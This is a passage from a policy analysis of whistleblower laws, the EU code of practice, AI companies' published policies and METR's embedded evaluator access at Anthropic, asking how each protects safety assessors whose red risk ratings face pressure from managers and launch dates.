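Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. An assessor who expects her company to release a model without dealing with serious risks could therefore qualify for protection before the release, when she might not yet have a violation to report under SB 53.

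The directive may not protect a routine red report. A model can exceed a company's own limit without breaching the AI Act. The directive protects reports made through a company's internal reporting channel or to an authority, and a status report to the head of safety may be neither. Member states can adopt broader rules.

Many safety staff at these companies work in California or London, where the directive doesn't apply. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who tells her employer that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, if she reasonably believes that this is true and that reporting it is in the public interest. The Act could protect an assessor at Google DeepMind's London office who reports red status.

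### What the EU's code of practice expects of companies

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses both retaliation and the incentives of safety staff. A company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's measure on "healthy risk culture" describes setting incentives for staff who assess risks, and giving them enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. It also mentions open challenges to decisions about risk, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy.

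No other provision discussed here comes as close to the assessor's problem. If Larch's maker let the launch manager influence her promotion, it would be hard to argue that she had enough independence. But the code offers these points as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could neglect one and still claim to have such a culture. The code's example on retaliation concerns workers who give information to the authorities or publish it, and she has done neither.

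The code also addresses pressure from launch dates. Signatories promise not to release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But they set the criteria for that judgement themselves, so a company can influence which red reports would stop a release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measure on risk culture. Meta refused to sign, so its safety staff have no such promise from the company, though it must still comply with the AI Act.

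### What the companies promise their staff

Company policies matter most where the law leaves a gap. A company could close the main gap by stating that nobody may be penalized for an honest risk rating, but the policies that companies have published mostly protect people who report violations.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a rough comparison in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and according to the index, it did so after the press revealed its restrictive exit agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among those that had not published theirs.

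A grade for publishing a policy doesn't measure how a company treats its staff. OpenAI got the best grade, then faced the dispute over its three researchers a little over a year later. An unpublished policy may be generous, but outsiders can't check it and job candidates can't compare it with a competitor's.

| Company | Retaliation and anonymous reports | Route to the board | Agreements not to criticise the company |
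|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policy forbids retaliation, and staff can use an anonymous hotline | Quarterly, under SB 53 | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Promises protection to people who report noncompliance with its scaling policy, anonymously or by name | Quarterly, under its own policy and SB 53 | Promised in 2024 not to use them to stop staff raising safety concerns |
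| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report violations | Quarterly, under SB 53 | No equivalent public promise specific to AI safety |
| Meta | Its code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report violations | Quarterly, under SB 53 | No equivalent public promise specific to AI safety |
| xAI | Its 2025 risk framework mentions protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | Quarterly, under SB 53 | No equivalent public promise specific to AI safety |

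The third column is the same for all five companies because California's SB 53 requires it, at least for covered employees who work under Californian contracts. This is a good argument for legislation, because before SB 53 an employee's access to the board depended on her employer.

None of these promises clearly covers the assessor who lost a promotion, not even Anthropic's, which is the most detailed. If the company launched Larch against its own rules, she could file a complaint based on her rating, and she would have firmer protection for the complaint than for the rating itself.

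### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

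Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

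If an Anthropic employee worried, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers did, that a new design would hide more of a model's reasoning, the exclusion of model architecture might leave METR without the information to judge whether she was right. The exclusion of privileged material may also keep METR from seeing a warning that managers had sent through the company's lawyers.

METR has a stronger position than Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more and could publish without approval. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

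METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

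Disclosing redactions is much better than editing silently, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have drawn different conclusions from it.

OpenAI first let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems in a pilot, and it announced terms for embedded evaluators on 16 November. Before that, both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it examines or depend on it financially. This removes one reason for leniency, but an evaluator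 that wants to keep its access still has a reason to be lenient.

Embedded evaluators could help the assessor on Larch if she could speak to them safely. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic employees therefore have less reason to fear that an ordinary conversation with METR will count as a leak. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, where an assessor could mention that her red rating had become amber.

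Encouragement from the company is not a legal right, and METR has no say in promotions. The public description of METR's work at Anthropic does not mention checking what happens to assessors' careers after a red report.

### Coverage of the four pressures

The table shows whether each provision helps against each of the four pressures that can turn a red report into a milder one. "Partly" means that the provision helps in some cases or that its effect depends on how the company applies it.

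| Provision | Career risk | Launch date | Pay | Editing by managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly, if the report reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation | Partly, if launching would break the company's published framework | Only if a pay decision is retaliation | Partly, through quarterly disclosures to directors |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Partly, mainly through the older Whistleblower Act | Partly, if launching would break the company's published framework | Only if a pay decision is retaliation | Partly, through disclosures to directors and, from 2028, audits |
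| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, though the state's general whistleblower law may help | Little, beyond requiring a published framework | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Partly, if the report reveals an actual or likely breach | No | Only if a pay decision is retaliation | No |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Partly, as an example of good practice | Partly, through a promise not to release models with unacceptable risks | Partly, through incentives for unbiased assessment | Partly, through open challenge to decisions |
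| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Partly, if the company fails to respond to a specific danger | No | Only if a pay decision is retaliation | No |
| Companies' own policies | Partly, mostly for people who report violations | No | No | Partly, where complaints reach the board |
| METR's access at Anthropic | No | No | No | Partly, because METR can publish its own findings, subject to redactions |
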